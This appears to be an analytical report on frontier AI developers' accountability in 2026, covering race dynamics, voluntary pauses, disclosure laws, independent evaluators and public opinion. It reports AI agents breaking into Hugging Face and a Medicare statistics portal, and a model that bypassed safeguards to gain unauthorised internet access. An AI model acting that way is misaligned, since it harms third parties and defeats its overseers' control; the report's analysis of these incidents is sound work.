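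Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals' capabilities raises the danger, while Fudenberg and Koh found that information about whether rivals have stopped usually lowers it. These results are compatible, and they suggest that companies should let outsiders verify a pause without telling competitors exactly how far they have got. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also credits Fudenberg and Koh with finding that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, so complete secrecy would not work either. Faster detection also has a drawback, because a firm that can quickly confirm that a rival has stopped may be tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

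Fudenberg and Koh also show that competing firms never stop developing a technology earlier than a monopolist would. A company with no rivals would still develop it until the risk to its own profits outweighed the gain, so competition can explain only the added danger from developing it further.

Other recent models change who is racing and who gets hurt. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that dividing an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed, which agrees with most earlier results on extra teams. In the race game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), the unsafe choice earns more in every round, but each use of it raises the risk that the company will lose everything it has earned. No other company bears that risk. Real accidents can hurt both the company responsible and others. The agents that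 broke into Hugging Face harmed another company, but Altman told Axios and others that the breach also forced OpenAI to pause its own training.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that it is in a country's or company's interest to race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. It argues that the payoffs usually assumed overstate the benefits of winning and ignore that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If this is right, a company that races and cites competitive pressure as its excuse has helped create that pressure.

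### How far the trap is an excuse

Unlike the driver who has a heart attack at the wheel and cannot brake, a firm in the two-firm game can use its safeguards, though it will lose 3 if its rival doesn't. Its excuse is therefore that it would have lost too much by acting well, which is weaker than having had no control. Criminal courts generally accept duress as a defence when the threat is death or serious injury, but much less readily when the threat is to income. It is hard to see why the prospect of losing a market would entitle a company to put strangers' lives at risk.

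The excuse also covers only safeguards that would slow a company enough to affect the race, so it does not cover an alarm that would have caused no delay. To blame competition for its decision to resume cyber tests on 7 July, OpenAI would have to show that waiting a few more days would have done it real damage, yet it accepted a broader pause in September.

The trap also doesn't excuse a company for failing to ask for a rule. In the game, each firm gains 3 if someone enforces safeguards on both. A firm that opposes such a rule either thinks it will win the race or doesn't believe it is trapped.

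### "If we don't, someone else will"

Companies also argue that restraint would achieve nothing because a rival would build the same system anyway. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this reasoning in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He distinguished it from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He answered that claim by imagining a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat a hundred beans each. If each bandit takes one person's bowl, each plainly does harm. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, no villager can notice what any one bandit took, but they all go just as hungry. Glover assigned each bandit a hundredth of the harm. By the same reasoning, a company can't excuse itself by saying that its work sped up the race too little for anyone to measure.

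The claim that someone else will do it is harder to answer, because refusing does not help the victims if a replacement would do exactly the same thing. Glover took this argument seriously, but thought people rely on it too readily and forget side effects, such as the example that a refusal sets for others.

Derek Parfit, who developed Glover's bandit case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), gave a more direct reply. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Each shooter can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference on its own. This argument fits the AI race fairly well, because the rivals are already building, but it fits less well for a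 lone scientist who turns down a weapons job, since his replacement has not yet done anything.

A competitor is also rarely an exact replacement, since it may arrive months later or take different precautions. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers use the time to make the models safer. If that is right, a rival's later release can't be treated as the same outcome.

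AI companies often rely on a stronger version of this excuse, that whoever replaced them would be worse. Bernard Williams described such a case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist, opposes chemical weapons but is offered a job working on them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with more zeal. Williams used the case against utilitarianism, which seems to require George to take the job whatever his convictions.

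Anthropic's account of its origins resembles George's dilemma. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that he helped found the company because he believed the total risk from AI would be lower with a careful developer than without one. He calls the mechanism a "race to the top", in which good practices attract staff and customers until other companies copy them. As evidence, he says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which Anthropic practice had won them over. He claims that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice afterwards.

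Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company and that being in the lead also speeds up the field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that other companies follow Anthropic in both respects, and that the trade is poor if even the best practices are inadequate. This dispute is hard to settle because nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic. But if Anthropic joined the race because it would be safer than whoever might replace it, it needs to show that it was safer in the decision under examination, not just that it generally intends to be careful.

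### Whether the company entered the race knowingly

People who cause their own loss of control have a poor excuse. Hart's sea captain could hardly have defended himself by saying he was too drunk to steer. Similarly, a company that joined a race knowing where it would lead has a weaker claim to be its victim than one that found itself in a race already under way.

The main AI developers knew a good deal about the risks. Amodei writes that he was working on them by 2016, before Anthropic existed, and that he had asked himself whether to work in the field. The leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI and kept developing the technology. In an interview reported by Zee News, Vice President JD Vance said, "if you are building Frankenstein, stop." He also said he believed Amodei's fears were genuine.

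Vance's advice doesn't show that entering the race was wrong. If Amodei is right about the race to the top, Anthropic's entry may have made everyone safer. But a company that gives this defence is saying that it chose to enter the race for good reasons, so it should not also say that the race left it no choice.

### Whether it sought a binding rule

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). The letter asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that it does not call for a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, thezvi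 reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, but it leaves open whether any company would have to slow down.

Amodei's September essay went further, proposing that companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek a deal with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else. Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination among companies are legally difficult and need government support, and by November he was proposing legislation. OpenAI also asked for common standards that month. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI wanted them so that companies that take longer over safety don't suffer for it.

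Other executives denied that they needed a rule. Jensen Huang heads Nvidia, which sells chips to the AI companies. He told an audience in September that a company should not release a product unless it is confident the product is safe, and that market forces make new laws unnecessary. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote that every lab has the responsibility, the incentive and the ability to move at a safe pace, partly because users will avoid agents they can't trust and companies are liable for harm.

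If Huang and Zuckerberg are right, competition does not force developers to skip safeguards, and a developer that skipped one did so freely. They can't use this argument against regulation and then blame competitors after an accident. Their account of the market is also doubtful. Customers can punish a company for a product that fails them, but Hugging Face was harmed by a test, not by a product it had bought, and people outside a company may not know that it is running a dangerous test.

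*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) records Meta's claim that delaying a release "even by a month" could cause the United States to lose its lead. Yet Zuckerberg also cites Meta's decision to delay its own model, Muse, by several months for safety and security. The two are consistent if Meta means that a delay imposed on every American company would help China, while a delay by one company would not. But then competition with China does not prevent an individual company from waiting.

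Support for regulation does not prove good motives either. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* suggests that large companies ask for rules at least partly to secure their own position and raise their competitors' costs. That may be true, but the excuse can be judged without settling the question of motive. It depends on whether the company supported a rule that would have bound it as well, and whether its lobbyists asked for the same thing as its chief executive.

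### Whether it slowed down where it could

At the same September event, Sam Altman of OpenAI criticised companies that promise to slow down or behave responsibly only if others do. "There should be no qualifier on that," he said. Anthropic had added such a qualifier in February, when it rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

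This amounts to making the excuse in advance. That is candid, since nobody could later claim to have been misled. But it makes a pause least likely in a close race, when Armstrong and colleagues would expect the winner to take the greatest risks. Altman's standard is better for safeguards that protect outsiders. It is less clearly right for the overall pace of research, because a company that stops alone might hand the lead to a more careless one.

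The companies' actions over the rest of the year are better evidence than either statement. OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face breach. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them bypassed safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company called this a "real competitive cost" and complained that it had to make such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

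Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November, moving the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, a period that could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

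These decisions disprove the absolute claim that no company can slow down alone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all did so in 2026, for weeks or months. Anthropic's delay is the most telling case because it did not follow an accident. After an accident, a company has selfish reasons to stop, such as avoiding another one, so OpenAI's pauses reveal less about what it would give up for others.

The losses from the pauses are much harder to estimate. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check the new one. The company released new models in September and on 9 November, so it did not have to put off sales. Its shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day. The post accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already mentioned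 one in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continued and will make up for part of the lost time.

A pause that set developers back only a little undermines their excuse more than one that set them back a lot, since it means that they could have been more cautious all along. A sceptic may also conclude that the pause was mostly for show. Amodei has described another decision that set Anthropic back more. According to Tech Trenches, he wrote in October that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead.

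None of this proves that a company could wait for a year, or that a smaller one could wait at all. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion less than two weeks before it announced its delay. Competitors also did not necessarily wait, since Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in the same month that OpenAI paused. A judge should therefore reject the excuse if the company would have had to wait only a few weeks, unless it can show unusual hardship, and should take the excuse more seriously the longer the wait would have been.

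Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that a pause is more likely to spread if rivals can see it. This is the best argument for letting in outside evaluators, as Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to do. thezvi reports that the evaluators have not received the full access that an employee has, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

### Rivals who police one another

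The American nuclear industry began policing its own members after the accident at Three Mile Island. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, according to *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, a Live Science opinion piece by Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters. Every utility with a reactor suffered for the failures at one plant. The Kemeny Commission had urged the industry to set and enforce its own safety standards, and in December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to do so.

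INPO sends teams that include staff from other utilities to inspect plants. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard study, describes meetings where chief executives learned how INPO had rated one another's plants. An executive whose plant did badly had to face colleagues who knew that an accident there could ruin them too. In the two-firm game, this pressure is a way to make a careless firm take account of the loss of 2 that it inflicts on its rival.

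Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much success. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after operators were found asleep on duty, and the owner's leadership changed only after that. Rees concluded that INPO needed the regulator's backing. Bhardwaj likewise wants the state to enforce any similar arrangement among AI companies, and warns that without public authority it could turn into a cartel or a publicity exercise.

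The comparison has other weaknesses. American utilities in 1979 were mostly regional monopolies, so they could share safety lessons without losing customers. AI companies compete for the same customers, and what an inspector learns about a model may be worth billions to a rival. Nuclear material is also easier to count than software, and a reactor is harder to hide than a copied model. INPO did not ask utilities to generate less electricity, whereas an agreement among AI companies to slow down might break competition law.

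INPO also keeps its plant evaluations confidential. This probably makes operators more candid with inspectors, but people who live near a reactor can't read the industry's evaluation of it.

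## Checking what developers told the public, and when

Competition might explain why a developer went without a safeguard, but it rarely explains why the developer didn't tell the public about a danger, because telling people takes far less time than removing the danger. Developers publish a lot, so a judge needs a standard for deciding whether they told people anything useful.

### Four tests for a warning

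The US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, proposed such a standard in *Improving Risk Communication* (1989). It defined risk communication as an exchange of information and opinion, so experts have to listen as well as talk. The exchange succeeds if people understand the issues better and are satisfied that they are adequately informed, within the limits of available knowledge. They don't have to agree with the experts, so communication can succeed even if a town understands the risks of a reactor and rejects it.

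In *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged* (1995), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described how organisations learn to communicate about risk. They start by trying to get the numbers right, then tell people the numbers, then explain what they mean. If people still object, the organisation points out that they have accepted similar risks before, then that the risk is a good deal for them. Later it tries treating them with respect, and finally it makes them partners, who have a say while the decision is still open. Each stage builds on the earlier ones, since partners still need correct numbers. AI developers mostly publish and explain test results, which puts them at the second and third stages.

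Many organisations assume that people object only because they lack facts. Critics call this the deficit model, and the sociologist Brian Wynne gave the best-known argument against it in *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992). After fallout from Chernobyl reached the hills of Cumbria in northern England in 1986, the British government restricted the sale of sheep and said the restrictions would last about three weeks, but on some farms they lasted for decades. Scientists had relied on how radioactive caesium behaves in clay soils, but caesium stays available to plants for much longer in the acid, peaty soils of the hills. The farmers knew their land, but nobody had asked them about it. They also remembered official secrecy about a 1957 fire at the nearby Windscale nuclear site. They had good reasons for distrust that a leaflet about radiation would not have addressed.

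Product law also includes a duty to warn, which the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) summarises. A seller who learns of a danger after a sale should warn people if the risk is substantial, the seller can identify those at risk, they probably don't know about the danger, they could act on a warning, and the danger justifies the trouble of warning them. Ignorance is a limited defence, as asbestos manufacturers found in *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), when a federal appeals court held them to the knowledge of an expert, including what proper testing would have shown them.

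These sources suggest four tests for a warning. It should be timely, arriving while the hearer can still do something. It should be accurate, including about what the sender doesn't know. It should be usable, meaning the hearer can understand it and act on it. And it should be believable, given who sent it and the sender's past behavior. The same message can pass these tests for an engineer and fail them for a voter, so anyone judging a warning has to consider who received it.

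A judge also has to compare what a company said in public with what it knew in private. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes found that 63% to 83% of the warming projections by ExxonMobil's scientists between 1977 and 2003 were accurate. In public, the company emphasised the uncertainty of such projections.

### The Medicare portal, date by date

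In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the aftermath from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. The dates below are in Australian time, so the breach falls a day later than in American accounts.

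| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
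| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises to a parliamentary inquiry | 109 |

The first 54 days of delay were mainly due to poor monitoring, since OpenAI could not report a breach it hadn't noticed. It found the breach while reviewing old runs after the Hugging Face incident. The next 29 days are harder to excuse. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He accepted that partial information would have been better. OpenAI could have told the agency that an agent seemed to have got into the portal and sent the details later. During those 29 days, the flaw stayed open to anyone else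 who found it.

OpenAI also chose the wrong audience for its email, sending it to an address where members of the public report security flaws. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon's explanation that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. Those counterparts could use the message because it described the flaw and offered evidence, and they shut the portal within five days. The message also seems to have been accurate. OpenAI wrote that it had found no sign that the agent had read patient records, and a government briefing later said much the same, although the agency was still checking its logs. But the minister hadn't heard about the breach, so she could not decide whether to tell the public.

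The government also caused some of the delay. The prime minister's office heard of OpenAI's email nine days after it was sent, partly because the agency had rated the incident as low impact. On 18 September the agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public later that month. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay, but his government had been considering how to control the news.

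OpenAI deserves credit for reporting the breach at all. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that it might otherwise have gone undiscovered. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, the victim found the intrusion on its own and reported it to the police, according to Fortune. If regulators punish a late report as heavily as no report, the next company may keep quiet. Regulators should punish the delay instead. OpenAI has since shown that the delay was avoidable, because it told the government of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours.

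### What state law requires developers to disclose

OpenAI might not have had to report the Medicare breach even if it had happened in California. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators were involved. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about that risk. They also have to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

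But the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that copies unpublished health statistics probably meets neither condition. Officials may learn of incidents in time under the law, but citizens won't, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the emergency services office will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027.

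New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires a published safety framework and cuts the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups it with the other two as transparency legislation that requires developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical incidents. He writes that Anthropic helped to pass all three.

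Anthropic later circulated a draft federal bill that would have undone much of this. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, objects that the draft would have barred states from requiring companies to publish safety plans, get independent evaluations or report incidents. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled it better, and the company has said it will rewrite the part that overrides state law. Its June proposal included prompt incident reporting at the federal level, so it was not trying to abolish disclosure. Even so, a company that cites its support for state transparency laws as proof of openness also has to answer for the draft.

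Australia's government is considering mandatory reporting of AI security incidents, which OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome. A useful rule would cover any unauthorised entry into someone else's system and require the company to tell the victim as well as the government, because the victim is usually the only party that can fix the vulnerability.

### What the transparency indices measure

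The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, compares what companies disclose about their models. A company gets one point for each of 100 items it discloses, such as where its training data came from, how much computing power it used and how people use the model. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies scored about 41 on average, down from 58 a year earlier, although the researchers had also changed some items and added companies.

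The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for slower AI development, publishes the AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. They used public documents and the companies' survey answers.

| Company | Transparency Index (out of 100) | AI Safety Index |
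|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Not graded |
| Anthropic | 46 | C+ |
| Google | 41 | C |
| OpenAI | 35 | C+ |
| DeepSeek | 32 | D |
| Meta | 31 | D |
| Alibaba | 26 | D− |
| xAI | 14 | D |

IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. But IBM's models are less capable than a frontier developer's, so its score doesn't show that a frontier developer could disclose as much without helping rivals or criminals. Disclosure is also different from safety. DeepSeek disclosed slightly more than Meta, and both got a D for safety. The safety grades involve more judgement than the disclosure scores, and the institute's campaigning is a reason to check the individual indicators before relying on the letter grade.

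Both indices mainly reward companies for publishing information, so they are useful for checking whether a company hid something its competitors disclosed. They are much weaker evidence that a company warned anyone in time. OpenAI shared the highest grade in December 2025, but within the next nine months it took 29 days to tell Australia about a breach it had already recorded.

### Whether evaluators may publish without consent

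Citizens can't check most of what a developer publishes, so they depend on outsiders who can. In September, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But in the Reuters report *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, carried in The Indian Express, two unnamed people familiar with the negotiations said that on 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. One of them said that Anthropic's position appeared to have changed by 8 October.

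Anthropic replied that the claim did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with would decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

Companies do have reasons to keep some safety information private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some of it would help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive. But a trade secret can also be evidence of danger. For instance, a model's architecture may determine whether anyone can follow its reasoning, and following its reasoning is one of the main ways to catch it misbehaving. A company that is allowed to withhold the architecture may therefore also be withholding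 the reason for concern.

An opinion piece in Financial Express sensibly proposes that the company be allowed to correct errors and point out security risks, but that an independent reviewer decide what to leave out of the public version. That version would still include the evaluator's conclusion and the reasons for any redactions.

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes fairly close to this. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing what they cover. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, however, need approval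 to publish, so a favourable report from one of them is weak evidence.

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert human control, and stresses the team's right to explain the limits of its work publicly. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the detailed terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

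Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, welcomes the agreements despite the limits on access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, objecting that OpenAI can choose which staff some of the assessors speak to. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the article's main point holds because OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

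A formal right to publish doesn't free evaluators from all pressure. METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by its conclusions, but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in future had influenced how they drafted and redacted it. The obvious remedy is a law that requires evaluation, so that a company that dislikes a report can't keep the next evaluator out.

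### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Employees can also tell outsiders what a company knows. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal reconstructed the events in an article that Hindustan Times carried as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, and both sides agree on part of the account. The researchers had been arguing that companies should keep models' written reasoning visible to humans. In September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak investigation and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had used disappearing messages in the app Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had worked on METR's investigation.

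The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any. Korbak, who was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, says the company told him, only verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. Balesni says he removed company secrets from a proposal before sharing it with Greenblatt and had permission to discuss it with him. Wang says the reason she heard was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

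OpenAI's research leaders say an investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), they refer to "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, and deny that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had not approved Signal for such conversations, but that its use was not the only reason for the firings. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email itself.

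Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which account is right. Wiblin thinks the reasons the researchers say they were given looked like pretexts, because they were so weak and differed so much from one another. His suspicion is fair, but those reasons come from the people who lost their jobs. A company may also dismiss someone for leaking even if that person has raised safety concerns. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, but that is a weaker reason for silence when the three researchers are themselves asking for an explanation. As with a missing safety record, the party that holds the evidence should have to produce it. OpenAI could show it to an independent reviewer without publishing trade secrets.

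Whatever OpenAI's motive was, the dismissals may discourage warnings, because other employees have to guess what is safe to say. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations. He has a stake in the dispute, but the fear would be reasonable if staff have no clear written rule about what they may tell an auditor. California's SB 53 protects employees who manage the most serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to a responsible person inside the company, but not if they talk to a non-profit such as METR. In 2024, according to VentureBeat, AI company employees signed a letter asking for an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent organisations, which would cover this gap.

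### "We warned you"

Developers can reply that they spoke up years ago and few people listened. Amodei makes a version of this argument in his June essay. He writes that Anthropic strongly suspected AI would soon transform every area of policy, but most policymakers saw it as closer to the latest consumer app, so it was hard to persuade them to do more than leave the industry alone. Anthropic argued for transparency laws, which he says were not enough but seemed like all that was possible.

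This defence is partly reasonable. The warnings were early, and legislators can act on a request for a transparency law. But three states did act on it, so it would be too strong to claim that nobody believed the companies. Amodei also admits that the dangers had not yet appeared and that their shape was unclear, which made it hard even for people who wanted rules to design good ones. Policymakers who hesitated in 2023 had some of the same reasons as Anthropic, which thought that detailed legislation might miss the real risks.

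Sellers have particular trouble being believed, because people give more weight to a message that goes against the speaker's interest. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Walster, Aronson and Abrahams had students read arguments attributed to either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded few people when he argued for weaker courts, which would have benefited him, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones.

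It is unclear whether a warning about AI goes against the developer's interest, because it may bring regulation and frighten customers but can also attract investors. People who hear only that AI might end the world can't easily tell whether the developer is admitting a danger or marketing its product. The admission is clearer when a developer reports that a named system broke into a named website, because no company would choose that as marketing. Changing positions can also make a developer harder to trust. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models, and in 2025 he told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. He may have had good reasons to change his mind, but a senator who had doubted his first statement would have seen the second as confirming that doubt.

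Developers' conflict of interest doesn't justify ignoring their warnings altogether. Academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and Hinton had left Google by then. A legislator who distrusted the companies could have asked those academics instead.

Experiments suggest that warnings change what people believe. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, showed news headlines to 10,800 people in three online experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about harms already occurring. People were still much more concerned about the immediate harms. The experiments measured worry shortly after participants read a headline, so they don't show whether anyone later supported a law or voted differently.

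Worry alone may not lead people to act. Leventhal, Singer and Jones (1965) gave Yale students booklets about tetanus, some more frightening than others. The more frightening booklets increased students' intention to get vaccinated, but how many actually did so depended on whether they were also given a campus map showing the health centre, its opening hours and a request to plan a time to go. About 28% of the students who received these instructions got the injection, compared with 3% of those who did not. The study had only about 60 students, and getting vaccinated is much easier than getting a law passed, so the exact figures don't carry over to AI. The result still supports the test of usability, because the students already knew where the health centre was, and a concrete plan made them more likely to go.

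Legislators respond to information as well. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy. More of them opened links and showed interest in a seminar when the message contained a story or expert information than when it only introduced the organisation sending it. Stories worked about as well as expert information. These are small steps compared with passing a bill, but the study suggests that policymakers' indifference depends partly on how people approach them.

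### When a warning moves responsibility to its hearer

A 1965 summary of American product law let a seller who had given a warning assume that people would read and obey it. The American Law Institute abandoned that approach in 1998. A warning does not excuse a company that could reasonably have made the product itself safer, partly because people miss or forget warnings.

The same reasoning applies to developers and the public. A warning can give people a new duty if they can understand it and act on it. Once Services Australia's staff had read OpenAI's email and confirmed the flaw, they had a duty to close the portal. If they had left it open for another month, they would have deserved much of the blame for a second break-in. But they had no control over how OpenAI trained and monitored its agents, so that duty stayed with OpenAI.

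The 2023 statement on extinction risk gave legislators a reason to use their power to hold hearings and demand evidence, but it gave ordinary citizens much less to act on. A developer that wants to share responsibility with citizens has to tell them which safeguard is missing and who could require it, early enough for them to press for it.

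## Testing the claim that the public was not paying attention

A developer accused of warning the public badly can reply that nobody would have listened to a better warning. The student columnist who blamed apathetic voters for leaving AI to corporations would probably agree. The claim that the public wasn't paying attention can mean that people don't care about a danger, don't know about it, or don't act on it. One can be true without the others. Someone who worries about AI may never have heard of their state's safety law, and someone who knows the law well may never have voted. A poll that measures worry therefore can't show that people are informed, and people may be worried even when turnout is low.

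### Whether people care

The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and was still 50% in 2025. In a 2024 Pew survey, 58% of Americans worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% worried that it would go too far.

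People elsewhere also want regulation. Social Europe (2026) reports on SCOaPP-11, a survey of 24,493 people in 11 rich countries. In every country a majority wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in Britain. The article dates the survey to both spring 2024 and 2024–2025, but either date is before the incidents of 2026. Support for strict rules on AI at work was highest when job losses brought firms no extra profit, and lowest when new jobs appeared alongside the losses.

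Telling a pollster that you want a regulator takes little effort, so a better test of public attention is whether AI affected how people voted. Polls from the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 seem to contradict each other on this. In CNN's voter poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them "a major factor", a total of 56%. But Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, found that AI drove the vote of only 1%. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that Cygnal's chief executive, Brent Buchanan, gave that figure in a webinar.

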